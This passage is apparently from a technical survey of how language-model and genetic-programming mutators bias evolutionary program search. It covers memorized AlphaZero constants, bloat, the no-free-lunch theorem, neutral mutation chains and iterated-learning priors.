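*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses memorization directly. Li, Schultz and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game. The search evolved general rules for deciding which moves to explore, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the code. The researchers trained on 50 games in five independent runs and compared the results with 15 established methods.

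The main baseline was PUCT, the selection rule used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. On average, the evolved rules outranked PUCT in 62% of 19 existing games held out of training and in 70% of 360 newly generated games. The new games are the stronger evidence because the model could not have memorized strategies for them. When trained neural networks guided the play, the evolved rules and PUCT performed about equally well.

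Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that the model did more than recall published algorithms. The starting program was minimal, with a fixed exploration constant of 2.0, and the prompts contained no source code from AlphaZero or similar engines. The evolved rules adapt to properties of each game, such as the number of legal moves, whereas people tune the usual engines for particular games. The five runs also arrived at different and sometimes unusual formulas. One of them replaced the customary logarithm with

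1.25 + 1.75 · N / (N + max(100, 0.5 · S)),

where N is the number of visits to a position and S is the total number of simulations.

The constants tell a different story. In the comparison that Li and colleagues print, AlphaZero's exploration schedule is

1.25 + ln((N + 19,652) / 19,652).

All five evolved schedules contain the number 1.25, and three of them also contain 19,652. Five independent searches might all arrive at a round-looking value like 1.25 because it works well, but three of them wouldn't arrive at 19,652 by chance. The model had most likely memorized AlphaZero's schedule and built on it.

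This borrowing probably did little harm. After 1,000 visits, the logarithm in AlphaZero's schedule adds only about 0.05 to the initial 1.25. Li and colleagues observe that 19,652 suits searches with millions of simulations, while practical searches on a limited budget use between 100 and 2,000. At that scale, replacing 19,652 with another large number would hardly change the score, so the familiar constant survived, as expected when candidates nearly tie. One run did replace 19,652 with 50, which makes the schedule rise much earlier.

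Li and colleagues also tested the most consistent evolved algorithm with each of its four special components removed in turn. With 50 milliseconds per move, each removal raised its win rate on the newly generated games by about five or six percentage points. They suggest the components may suit the evolutionary run, which fixed the number of simulations instead of the time. Whether or not that is right, elitist selection retains whole programs, so a component that the model tends to write can stay because it was in the same program as a useful one, even if it contributes nothing itself.

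### One loop for many goals

Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, applied a single search system to six kinds of task. The user supplies a scoring function and usually a starting text, which might be a program, a prompt or the design of an AI agent. Among the results:

- An evolved agent raised the accuracy of a Gemini Flash model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 32.5% to 89.5%.
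- Evolved scheduling rules cut cloud computing costs by 40%.
- Of the programs generated for graphics chips, 87% matched or beat the standard PyTorch versions.
- A program for packing 26 circles outperformed AlphaEvolve's published solution.

The models' preferences, whatever they were, did not prevent large gains on very different goals. This is good evidence that the method is retargetable in the everyday sense. It is not a test of changing the evaluator alone, because the starting text, the description of the goal and the language model also changed between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 each did part of the work.

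The evaluators returned explanations with their scores, such as error messages and timing data. In tests on three kinds of task, Agrawal and colleagues found that this feedback made the search converge four to six times faster than with scores alone and reach substantially better results. Some of the retargeting therefore happens through the prompt. This makes the head start more useful, but the tests don't show what the search would do if only the score changed.

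The tasks also limit the conclusion. Engineers have written a great deal about scheduling, graphics code and prompts, so good solutions may lie close to what the models already favor. A large improvement over a starting point doesn't show whether a better, less conventional program was available.

### Frequent small improvements

The waiting-time argument works best when progress comes in many small steps that the evaluator rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, looked for such a pattern in about 72,000 candidates from 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, bin packing and finding equations that fit data. Each run lasted 30 generations, with 10 new candidates in each. The elitist search ranked old and new candidates together, discarded the lowest-scoring ones when the pool was full, and drew parents from the top fifth.

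The best predictor of a run's final score was how often the run improved on its previous best. This rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's ability to solve the task without evolution. Novelty, measured as the distance between a candidate and everything earlier in the run, had almost no predictive value. Models whose offspring often beat their parents did well. Larger edits were associated with worse final scores, and the lower rate of such improvements accounted for nearly all of that difference.

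Part of this result is almost automatic, because a run's final score is the sum of its improvements, so a run with more of them tends to finish higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which some of the candidates were written by a model that was worse at refining solutions but similarly good at solving the task directly. Results worsened steadily on route planning and bin packing as this model wrote a larger share of the candidates, and the effect was weaker on prompt writing. They acknowledge that replacing the model changes other things too, but the experiment supports the idea that reliable small steps cause better results.

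The findings do not show that a preference for familiar code is harmless. A candidate can be new within a run and still be a textbook algorithm, or closely resemble its parent and still be unlike anything in the training data. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and versions of Llama 3, were also old by the time the study appeared.

Newer models may progress differently. Pelleriti and colleagues, whose models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, found that the typical run made a few large gains and then leveled off. The mutators most often adjusted numerical constants, but changes to a program's structure, its efficiency or the outside libraries it used were more likely to raise the score. This fits the head-start view, in which the mutator's habits waste proposals but the score still determines which edits survive.

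### How much a short run can correct

Selection can overcome the mutator's preferences only if the search has enough proposals. Smith's own experiments show what can happen when it has few. He asked a language model, GLM-4.7, to write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, and tested ten versions of an agent that revised its work in response to results. He ran each version ten times and compared the runs after 15 scored attempts. As a baseline, he drew many independent programs from the same model and calculated the expected score of the best of 15.

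Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent draws made with a simple prompt. The clearest exception was the version with the barest instructions, which contained little more than the problem and the previous attempt. It averaged 0.89, compared with about 0.85 for the best of 15 draws. But that advantage disappeared on separate genomic data, where the best program from any loop scored 0.877 and the best independent draw scored 0.876. Smith concludes that automated research of this kind consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what training has already put into the model.

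If he is right, the final program depends heavily on the proposal distribution, and the mutator gives the search more than a head start. However, his study covers one model and one task, on which both methods may have been close to the best possible score. The agents also revised their own work instead of evolving a large population. Most importantly, 15 attempts can reliably find only programs that the model writes fairly often. The waiting-time arithmetic predicts this result for so few attempts, and the result doesn't contradict what FunSearch achieved with a million samples.

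Many evolutionary runs are closer to Smith's budget than to FunSearch's. Pelleriti and colleagues studied runs of 100 iterations each. On mathematical tasks, the median winning program was six edits from the starting program, and the typical run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through. On contest problems, the median was four edits, and the typical run found its best program about halfway through. Both work out to roughly one successful edit for every 12 iterations. The route described earlier, with four edits of probability 2^−10 each, takes 4,096 proposals on average. A run of 100 proposals would have about a three-in-a-million chance of completing it.

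## The case that classical genetic programming is not neutral either

The third position is that random edits also favor certain programs, because each edit draws from some list of symbols, with some set of probabilities and under some size limit, and each of these choices makes some programs more likely than others. The first two positions, by contrast, treat the language model's preference as something added to a search that random edits would leave guided only by the evaluator's goal.

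*Search Bias, Language Bias, and Genetic Programming* (Whigham, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of bias. Language bias restricts the form of the programs a system can create, and search bias affects how it creates new ones. If the designer leaves loops off the symbol list, the system can never create a program with a loop. Search bias then makes some of the programs that the language allows more likely than others.

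### The price of a node

Genetic programming needs random trees to fill its first population and to supply new branches for subtree mutation. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the usual methods for generating them. The "grow" method starts at the top of the tree and draws each symbol at random from all the available functions, variables and constants until every branch ends in a variable or constant. Once a branch reaches a depth limit, the method draws only variables and constants.

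Suppose the list is {+, *, x, 1}, the draws are uniform, and there is no depth limit.

| Expression | Nodes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1/4 |
| x + x | 3 | 1/64 |
| x * x + x | 5 | 1/1024 |

When each node is drawn uniformly from x, 1, + and *, every extra node divides a program's probability by four, a penalty of two bits whatever the task. Drawing programs this way also favors some functions over others. Six five-node trees compute x² + x, among them x * (x + 1), and no shorter tree does, so five-node trees give this function a probability of 6/1024. The constant 1 has a probability of more than 1/4, because a single node is enough to produce it and some longer trees do too.

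Small changes to the list can greatly change the sizes of the programs that the search tries, even if the user only meant to supply an extra input in case it was useful. *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and Dignum, 2006) gives the average size of a grown tree as 1/(1 − *ap*), where every operation takes *a* arguments and each draw yields an operation with probability *p*. In the example, *a* = 2 and *p* = 1/2, so the average is infinite, even though half of all trees consist of a single node. Adding a variable, *y*, lowers *p* to 2/5 and the average to five nodes.

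The same price appears in the long-run behavior of the mutator. Suppose a neutral chain uses subtree mutation, picking each node of the current tree with equal probability and growing the replacement as above. This chain is exactly reversible, and its baseline distribution is

π0(T) ∝ s(T) · p(T),

where s(T) is the number of nodes in tree T and p(T) is the probability of growing T from scratch. To check this, suppose a mutation replaces subtree A with subtree B and turns T into T′. Let c be the probability of growing the part that stays the same, so that p(T) = c · p(A). The traffic from T to T′ is then

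s(T) · p(T) · (1/s(T)) · p(B) = c · p(A) · p(B).

The traffic in the other direction is the same, because A and B have symmetrical roles. With the four symbols above, the chain also needs a limit on tree size, because otherwise the weights have no finite sum. The limit doesn't change the ratios between the weights of the allowed trees.

The derivation of a second objective therefore applies exactly to this form of GP, whereas its main assumption holds only approximately for language models. Under π0, x + x is 9.6 times as common as x * x + x. At a selection strength of β = 100, the longer expression must score about 0.023 higher to become as common as the shorter one, whatever the evaluator measures.

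GP users sometimes add a similar term on purpose. "Parsimony pressure" replaces the score f(x) with f(x) − c · ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the program's size and c is a user-chosen constant. If we ignore the slowly changing factor s(T), random growth with four symbols acts like parsimony pressure with c = (ln 4)/β, or about 0.014 per node at β = 100.

### Size limits, crossover and bloat

Designers limit the depth or size of programs to save computing time. In many systems, when an offspring exceeds the limit, its parent replaces it in the next generation. Poli, Langdon and McPhee explain that this rule makes extra copies of the parents whose offspring are most likely to exceed the limit, so the population fills with programs close to it. Depth limits produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while size limits produce long, stringy ones. Giving oversized offspring a score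 of zero avoids the problem. The language-model system of Hemberg and colleagues also keeps the parent when the model's reply is badly formatted, so it could favor programs that the model often fails to rewrite correctly.

Most GP systems rely less on mutation than on subtree crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Poli, Langdon and Dignum studied how crossover changes program sizes without selection. The average size stays the same, because crossover removes as much as it inserts on average. But the population moves toward a particular distribution of sizes, with many tiny programs and a few very large ones. Their formula for this distribution again multiplies a tree's size by the probability of growing it. They could not prove the formula in general, but it closely matched populations of 100,000 programs after 500 generations.

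In one of their examples, where programs average 27 nodes, a given one-node program is recreated about once every 16 crossovers, a given three-node program about once every 89, and a given 21-node program only once in more than 77 million. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, found the same waste on a standard test problem with the scores switched off, where very few programs were new by generation 200. Size limits further increased the share of tiny programs.

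When selection operates, the trend reverses and programs grow. This growth is called bloat when it brings no significant gain in score. Since crossover alone does not change the average size, selection must be involved. One explanation is that crossover keeps producing programs too small to solve most tasks, so selection favors larger parents and the average size rises in every generation. This theory predicts that a size limit should speed up growth at first, because it leads to more of these tiny programs, and Dignum and Poli observed this for the first 10 to 15 generations. Other theories are that useless code protects a program's behavior from disruptive edits, or that long programs with a given score outnumber short ones.

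In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let populations evolve for up to 100,000 generations on a small logic problem, and some programs grew past 100 million nodes. He saw signs of an eventual limit to this growth, but the distribution of tree sizes did not match the theory.

Bloat arises from selection and crossover together and disappears when selection stops, so it is not strictly a second objective. Still, it appears even when the evaluator doesn't measure program size, and the user did not ask for it. It also shows that neutral chains, which run without selection, are limited evidence of what an ordinary run will produce. A neutral test of crossover would suggest that GP favors tiny programs, while an ordinary run with the same operator can fill up with huge ones.

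### What random programs compute

A randomly generated program can still behave very predictably. With six input bits and one output bit, there are 2^64 possible functions, about 18 quintillion, and only two of them are constants. Yet a long random program made of ordinary instructions almost certainly computes one of those two, because ordinary instructions lose information, as Langdon (2018) explains in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*. If a program replaces two bits with their logical AND and the result is 0, no later step can recover the original bits. If programs can overwrite their inputs, a long enough sequence of such steps erases all information about those inputs. Langdon also found, in *How many Good Programs are there?* (2003), that the non-constant functions random programs compute are mostly simple.

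A different function set gives the opposite result. The Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. Applying the gate again undoes the change, so no information is lost. As a random circuit of such gates gets longer, every function that reversible gates can compute becomes equally likely.

That even spread isn't necessarily useful. Langdon tested reversible circuits on the six-multiplexer, a problem in which two input bits determine which of the other four the circuit should output. About one in ten million random ten-gate circuits solved it. The theoretical chance is only about one in 18 quintillion for very long circuits, where the distribution becomes even.

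These results weaken the idea of a neutral mutator. If every long program is equally likely, nearly all of the probability falls on constant functions. Making every function equally likely requires giving programs very unequal probabilities. A designer therefore has to introduce a bias by choosing what to treat evenly.

### Grammars

Many GP systems use a grammar, a set of rules for building legal programs, to evolve code in a language such as Python. *Understanding Grammatical Evolution*, a study of grammar design, includes a small arithmetic grammar with four options for an expression. Three options contain two smaller expressions each, and the fourth ends the branch. If a generator chooses evenly among the options, a random expression has a one-in-three chance of finishing.

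Two grammars can allow exactly the same programs but make different ones more likely. Dick and Whigham (2022), in *Initialisation and Grammar Design in Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Computation*, compared two such grammars for fitting formulas to data. In the first, an expression can be a two-part operation, a one-part function, a constant or a variable. With ten variables and even choices, a constant has a probability of 1/4 and each variable 1/40, so a constant is ten times as likely as any particular variable. The second grammar lists constants and variables together, which gives a constant and each variable the same probability, 1/33.

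These imbalances can be removed by duplicating rules until the proportions are even, but this is clumsy. For one benchmark, a published method that merged the grammar's categories and evened out the choices expanded the grammar from 22 rules to 3,300.

Selection overcame much of this bias in Dick and Whigham's experiments. Tree-based GP performed fairly consistently across the two grammars on four data sets, which supports the head-start view. It performed poorly on a different problem under two other grammars, apparently because good programs needed deeper trees than the depth limit allowed. Adjusting the settings fixed this. Poli, Langdon and McPhee conclude that "all such systems carry biases" and advise users to examine the biases instead of assuming they help.

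### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every mutator has a bias, are some biases better than others? David Wolpert and William Macready gave a precise answer to a narrow version of this question in their no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997.

The theorem concerns search methods that test programs from a finite set of candidates, each of which receives one of a finite set of possible scores. A method tests one candidate at a time, never repeats a candidate, and chooses the next one based on the scores seen so far. The theorem states that if every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, then after any given number of tests, all search methods have the same probability of having seen any particular sequence of scores. Their average performance is therefore identical by any measure that depends only on those scores.

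Suppose programs A, B and C each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible evaluators. One method tests A and then B. Another, which looks cleverer, tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each method finds a score of 1 within two tests under six of the eight evaluators. They do equally well because, when all eight evaluators have equal weight, the scores seen so far carry no information about untested programs, so whichever program is tested next is equally likely to score 0 or 1.

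The equal weighting is crucial because almost none of those evaluators resemble anything a person would write. Each is a table of scores, and Thomas English points out that almost all long tables are random. Fewer than one in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20. The table for a function from 32-bit integers to 32-bit integers takes up about 17 gigabytes, whereas a bin-packing evaluator is a short piece of code. It therefore belongs to the tiny, highly compressible minority, and similar packing rules often get similar scores under it.

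A search method can therefore beat blind testing on some evaluators only by doing worse on others, and it does well only where its bias fits the problem. Poli, Langdon and Dignum similarly argue that practical search can succeed on large problems only if it is biased toward the regions where solutions are dense.

One bias can still be far better than another on the evaluators that people actually use, as Lehman and colleagues showed in their repair experiment. The theorem gives no reason to expect a bias that suits one goal to suit the next, so a bias that fit well can fit badly once the evaluator changes. This applies to random edits as much as to a language model's edits.

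### A written bias and a learned one

As argued above, replacing a language model with random edits would not produce a search with only one objective. But this does not mean the language model's influence is harmless. If both mutators influence the result, both may lower the score the user gets, and the practical question is which influence the user can more easily predict and correct.

Defenders of GP can reply that its bias is written down in the symbol list, the probabilities and the limits, and that for simple operators anyone can calculate the effects before a run. A language model's bias comes from training on human code, and Hemberg and colleagues note that developers rarely share the training data. They also note that users shouldn't expect a prompt written for one model to transfer to another. Chacón Sartori and colleagues add that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning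 can change which continuations are likely.

*A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024) compares programs from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on a language model, with programs from grammar-guided genetic programming (GP). The Copilot programs were collected in June 2023, 100 for each task. On the beginner's exercise FizzBuzz, Copilot's typical program had about 9 lines and GP's about 30. When variable and function names are ignored, Copilot's 100 programs had only 13 different structures, while all 100 GP programs were different.

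On a task about Scrabble scores, the GP system received the value of each letter as a variable. Copilot wrote the values into its code, presumably because it had learned them in training. Both systems had outside knowledge of the game, but a reader could find it in the setup only for GP. This comparison can't be used to measure the mutators, because Copilot wrote whole programs from a description without any evolution, while selection and bloat had shaped GP's programs.

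| Criterion | Classical GP | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Ranges from mild to extreme, depending on the symbols and limits; two bits per node in the example above | Depends on the model and the prompt; users must estimate it by sampling |
| Visibility | The settings are explicit, and formulas exist for some operators without selection | Sampling reveals common proposals but misses rare ones |
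| Dependence on the task's meaning | None in the standard operators | Names, comments and instructions can all change the proposals |
| Ease of change | Users can edit symbols, probabilities or grammar rules, sometimes with unexpected side effects | Users can edit the prompt quickly, but with uncertain results; retraining is much more work |

Most of these differences are matters of degree. GP's bias is less transparent in practice than its settings suggest. Dignum and Poli describe the length biases of GP operators as often unknown or only partly known, and Langdon's long runs departed from theory. Conversely, a user with a model's weights can calculate the probability that it writes a particular text, but cannot list all the programs it favors.

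Some classical methods also learn their biases during a search. In *Grammatically-based Genetic Programming* (1995), Whigham let the grammar change during a run, which he called "learnt bias", and in his doctoral thesis he reported that feedback between the grammar and the population improved convergence. CMA-ES, a classical method for tuning numbers, also adjusts its proposal distribution as scores come in. But these methods learn from the current evaluator, so their biases can adapt to a new one, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed during the search.

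A language model's dependence on meaning is closer to a difference in kind. Suppose someone renames a variable in a packing rule from "remaining_space" to "v1". Subtree mutation makes the same edits with the same probabilities as before, because it ignores names. A language model may propose different edits, because the old name was a clue to the task. Making GP's bias stronger or weaker would not produce this sensitivity. Some GP variants do choose edits by their effect on a program's outputs, but they measure that effect with a fixed formula and have no access to the program's purpose.

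A second objective must stay the same when the evaluator changes. GP's penalty per node meets this condition exactly, whereas a language model's preferences can shift if the prompt reveals the new goal. This is awkward for anyone who regards GP as the purer method. GP's bias is easier to correct, however. In the four-symbol example, a user who knows β can cancel the penalty exactly by adding (s(T) · ln 4 − ln s(T))/β to the score, within whatever size limit applies. No comparable formula exists for a language model's preferences among algorithms.

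The calculations for GP also don't show which bias is stronger. A bias of two bits per node makes a 21-node tree about a trillion times less likely to grow than a one-node tree, whereas a language model can write a familiar function of that size in a single reply. A fair comparison requires running both kinds of mutator without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues did when they included a GP baseline in their neutral chains.

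## What language models do to programs when nothing is selected

If a mutator has preferences of its own, they should appear when no evaluator is present. Gurkan and colleagues looked for them with neutral chains in a small language for steering a simulated agent around a grid. A program can check whether a neighboring square is empty or contains a wall, a hazard or a resource. It can move the agent forward, turn it, or do nothing. IF chooses between two branches, WHILE repeats a step up to a limit, and PROGN carries out two steps in order. For example, this program turns left at a wall and otherwise moves forward:

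IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)

They also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the control flow but blanks out the specific tests, directions and actions. The skeleton of this example is IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION). Changing TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT gives a new program with the same skeleton, while putting the whole program inside a loop changes the skeleton.

At each step, the model received the current program, the list of allowed commands, and a one-line instruction to produce a variation. Any valid reply became the next program. If a reply was invalid, the software sent it back with the reason, up to five times, and then tried a backup model. Each chain continued for 300 accepted mutations. The prompts mentioned a grid-world agent but gave it no goal and included no scores, so the model had nothing to optimize.

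In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutated three starting programs under 50 wordings of the instruction, which made 150 chains. Of these, 71% visited fewer than 100 different programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. Classical subtree mutation, run for 150 chains from the same starting programs, averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, even with a limit on tree depth. So the model usually kept returning to a few structures even though the language allows many more.

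### Small edits and repeated programs

A low skeleton count could mean that the model pulls programs toward a few favored structures, or only that it makes small changes. A random operator that swapped one symbol at a time for another of the same kind would always keep the starting skeleton, despite having no preference for it. The GP baseline can replace most of a program in one step, whereas 19 of the 50 instructions specified a slight, minor, small, incremental or subtle change.

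The most extreme chains fit the small-edit explanation. Under the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", 30 chains from the medium-sized starting program visited an average of 1.7 skeletons. At least one Claude Sonnet 4 chain visited only one. These counts appear to include the starting program, since the highest is 301 for a chain of 300 steps. If so, a chain with one skeleton never left its starting structure.

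A random generator produced that structure. The medium-sized program nests one loop inside another and, in one place, turns the agent right if the square ahead is empty but moves it forward if the square is occupied. A chain that kept the skeleton left the nesting unchanged, though it may have changed these actions. A model with a strong preference for readable code would probably have simplified the nesting.

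However, small edits alone cannot explain how often the chains returned to exactly the same programs. From the medium-sized starting program, four of the instructions requesting small changes each led to only 8 to 12 programs in 300 steps. The starting skeleton has five tests with 12 possible settings each, six actions with four options each, and one choice between AND and OR. The number of programs that share it is therefore

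12^5 × 4^6 × 2 ≈ 2 billion.

An operator that randomly changed one symbol at a time would have 44 possible edits at each step, so it would rarely revisit a program. The model favors particular programs much more strongly than their number alone would explain.

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. One chain passed through several programs, then spent most of its 300 steps switching between the same two. A model has an even chance of making 150 such switches in a row only if each switch has a probability of about 99.5%. Gurkan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the near-certainty came from the model. Other chains stayed near one group of programs for dozens of steps, then jumped abruptly to a different group and stayed there.

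Similar cycles occur when models rephrase ordinary English. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences 50 times in a row, showing them only the latest version each time. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, they usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling delayed the repetition and produced many more distinct sentences. Switching between two prompts or two models also increased variety, but some sentences still came back.

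Each sentence in such a pair is an acceptable rewording of the other, and a model given only the current version has no information about whether it is undoing its previous change. The same is true of the programs. Real searches often give the model several programs at once, which might help prevent such reversals, but Pelleriti and colleagues found that full evolutionary systems also restore many lines they have deleted.

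It is unclear whether chains from different starting programs drift toward the same programs, as they should if the mutator has a single baseline distribution. Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs within each chain but did not report whether chains from different starts reached the same programs. The counts sometimes depended heavily on the starting program. Under the instruction "Produce a slightly altered version of the given program", the chain visited 4 programs from the small starting program, 41 from the medium one and 221 from the large one. The small program is the single command MOVE_FORWARD, so it has far fewer slight variations than the others. But with a single baseline distribution, the starting size should eventually stop mattering. Either 300 steps were too few, or the chains got stuck in separate sets of programs.

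### Prompts and models that kept exploring

Gurkan and colleagues then chose four of the instructions and ran 30 chains with each, all starting from the medium-sized program. The table gives the averages, with the GP baseline from the main experiment for comparison.

| Mutator | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Model, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
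| Model, "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Model, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical GP, subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

With one line changed, the same model went from almost no structural variety to as much as GP. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the study's abstract that convergence is intrinsic to mutation by a language model. The study's later description of convergence as the default outcome fits the data better.

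Gurkan and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which wordings would sustain exploration. From the small starting program, for example, an instruction to introduce "a change to the existing structure" led to 28 programs, while one asking for "structural changes" led to 124. But in their full results, only five instructions led to more than 20 skeletons from all three starting programs. Four of these were the only instructions in the set that contained a form of "creative" or the word "exploratory", and the fifth was the one asking for "structural changes".

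The model converged even when the prompt did not ask for small changes. With the neutral wording "Produce a program variant obtained via mutation", it produced only 10, 4 and 9 skeletons from the three starting programs. Unless asked for something unusual, this model tends to preserve most of a program's structure.

Variety also depended on the model. Seven models each ran one chain from the medium-sized program with each of the four instructions. The results ranged from Claude Sonnet 4, which visited as few as six programs, to GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, which never repeated a program in its most varied chain and visited up to 225 skeletons, well above the GP average. Reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in extra text before answering, increased variety in both models that ran with and without it. The models ranked in largely the same order for every instruction.

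These comparisons are tentative because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the main experiment, one Gemini chain with the "exploratory" instruction visited 162 programs from the medium-sized start, but 30 later chains with the same setup averaged 269. Retries also complicate the comparison, because GPT-5 Mini without reasoning needed up to 15 per step and a backup model to complete its chains. Some of its variety may therefore come from error correction.

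Variety of structure is also a poor guide to variety of behavior, which the study did not measure. Replacing TURN_LEFT with MOVE_FORWARD leaves the skeleton unchanged but can completely change where the agent goes. Conversely, GP may produce programs with many different skeletons that behave much the same, as Langdon's results on random programs would suggest. A search that keeps one skeleton might therefore still find a better program if the improvement needs only different tests or actions.

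### What a chain can reveal about a model's prior

Under certain conditions, a neutral chain can also reveal the model's prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each option before it is given any evidence. This idea comes from research on how human languages change.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language the speaker is using, and then produces sentences for the next learner. Let P(h) be the prior probability of language h and P(d | h) the probability that a speaker of h produces the sentences d. After hearing d, the learner assigns language h the probability

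P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the overall probability of those sentences. Suppose each learner chooses a language at random according to these probabilities. Then in the long run, the chain uses each language with exactly its prior probability, whatever sentences the first learner heard.

To see why, suppose the current speaker's language already follows the prior. The next learner hears sentences d with probability P(d), and therefore chooses language h with probability

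Σ_d P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h).

The last step holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to 1. So if one learner's language is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. If the chain can get from any language to any other and doesn't cycle among them with a fixed period, its distribution over languages approaches the prior wherever it starts.

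In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. After a few rounds, the predictions should reflect the model's prior for lifespans in general.

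They tested the method on a task about how strongly one thing causes another, using the recovered priors to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. The results modestly support the method. For causes that prevent an effect, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely, although the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger. For causes that promote an effect, the two priors did almost equally well.

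A program mutator resembles such a learner if it treats the parent program as an imperfect clue to the program the user wants. It would fill in the gaps from its expectations, and repeated mutation would reveal them. But the theorem doesn't apply directly. Zhu and Griffiths generated fresh data at each round from a known random process, whereas in a mutation chain the model's reply becomes its next input. The mutator is also told to change the parent, not to guess what it was meant to be.

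The theorem also fails if the model doesn't sample. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) demonstrates this with coin flips. The researchers show the model how many of 10 flips came up heads, and it predicts the number of heads in 100 more. They then simulate 10 new flips of a coin with the predicted bias, and repeat. Suppose the model always copies the observed proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes a prediction of 70 in 100. Chance moves the proportion up and down until a round produces all heads or all tails, and every later round then gives the same result.

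Such chains end at the extremes even though the model's prior doesn't favor two-headed coins. The average number of heads stays the same from round to round, so if every chain starts with 7 heads in 10, about 70% of them end at all heads. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior" and propose testing for it by changing the starting point. If the final distribution changes too, the chain isn't sampling from a prior.

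GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coin flips, with results close to those of the copying rule, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, and its predictions settled around an even split. On lifespans, every model tested reached similar distributions from different starting ages. The same model can therefore behave like a sampler on one task and almost like a fixed rule on another. The program chains may not pass this test, because the same instruction led to 4 programs from one start and 221 from another, and the two-program cycles look much more like a fixed rule than like sampling.

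A chain can also make a weak preference look strong. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews models in which each learner chooses the most probable language instead of sampling. In one of them, learners with a slight preference for regular grammar produced languages just as regular as those of learners with a stronger preference. Regularity depended instead on how many examples each learner heard, with fewer examples leading to more regular languages.

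If mutators behave this way, a conventional program could be 1,000 times as common as an unusual one in a neutral chain even though the model only slightly prefers it. The baseline distribution π0 would then be a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers one program to another. This matters little for the search, because selection has to overcome π0 however it arose.

### Repeated requests for readable code

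A chain can return to a few structures without showing a preference for readable, conventional code, for example by staying within a randomly generated skeleton. The grid language also has no libraries, comments, variable names or established practice, so it gives models little opportunity to show preferences about them.

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, studied ordinary code by giving 230 Java files from a public collection of well-known algorithms to GPT-5.1 with the request "Refactor this code for improved readability." Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. They fed each result back with the same request, for five rounds. They also started from two altered versions of every file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments.

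The prompt included an instruction to write readable code, so this was not a neutral chain. It can show what the model treats as readable, but not whether the model moves toward such code without that instruction. The table gives the share of lines left unchanged in each round.

| Round | Original files | Meaningless names and comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
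| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

In all three versions, the model did most of its rewriting in the first two rounds. The original files already followed good practice, but the model still changed more than half of their lines in the first round. It split the code into smaller functions, raising the average number per file from about three to six. It also removed most of the short inline comments. Peitek and colleagues infer that the model may have its own standard of readability, which doesn't entirely match human conventions.

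The evidence that different versions converged on the same code is weaker. The three versions of a file ended with similar numbers of functions and lines of code. But over the five rounds, the similarity score between the original files and those without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87, while the score between the original files and those with meaningless names rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. By this measure, the versions became about equally different from each other and did not converge on one text. However, the score compares only changed lines and ignores added and deleted ones.

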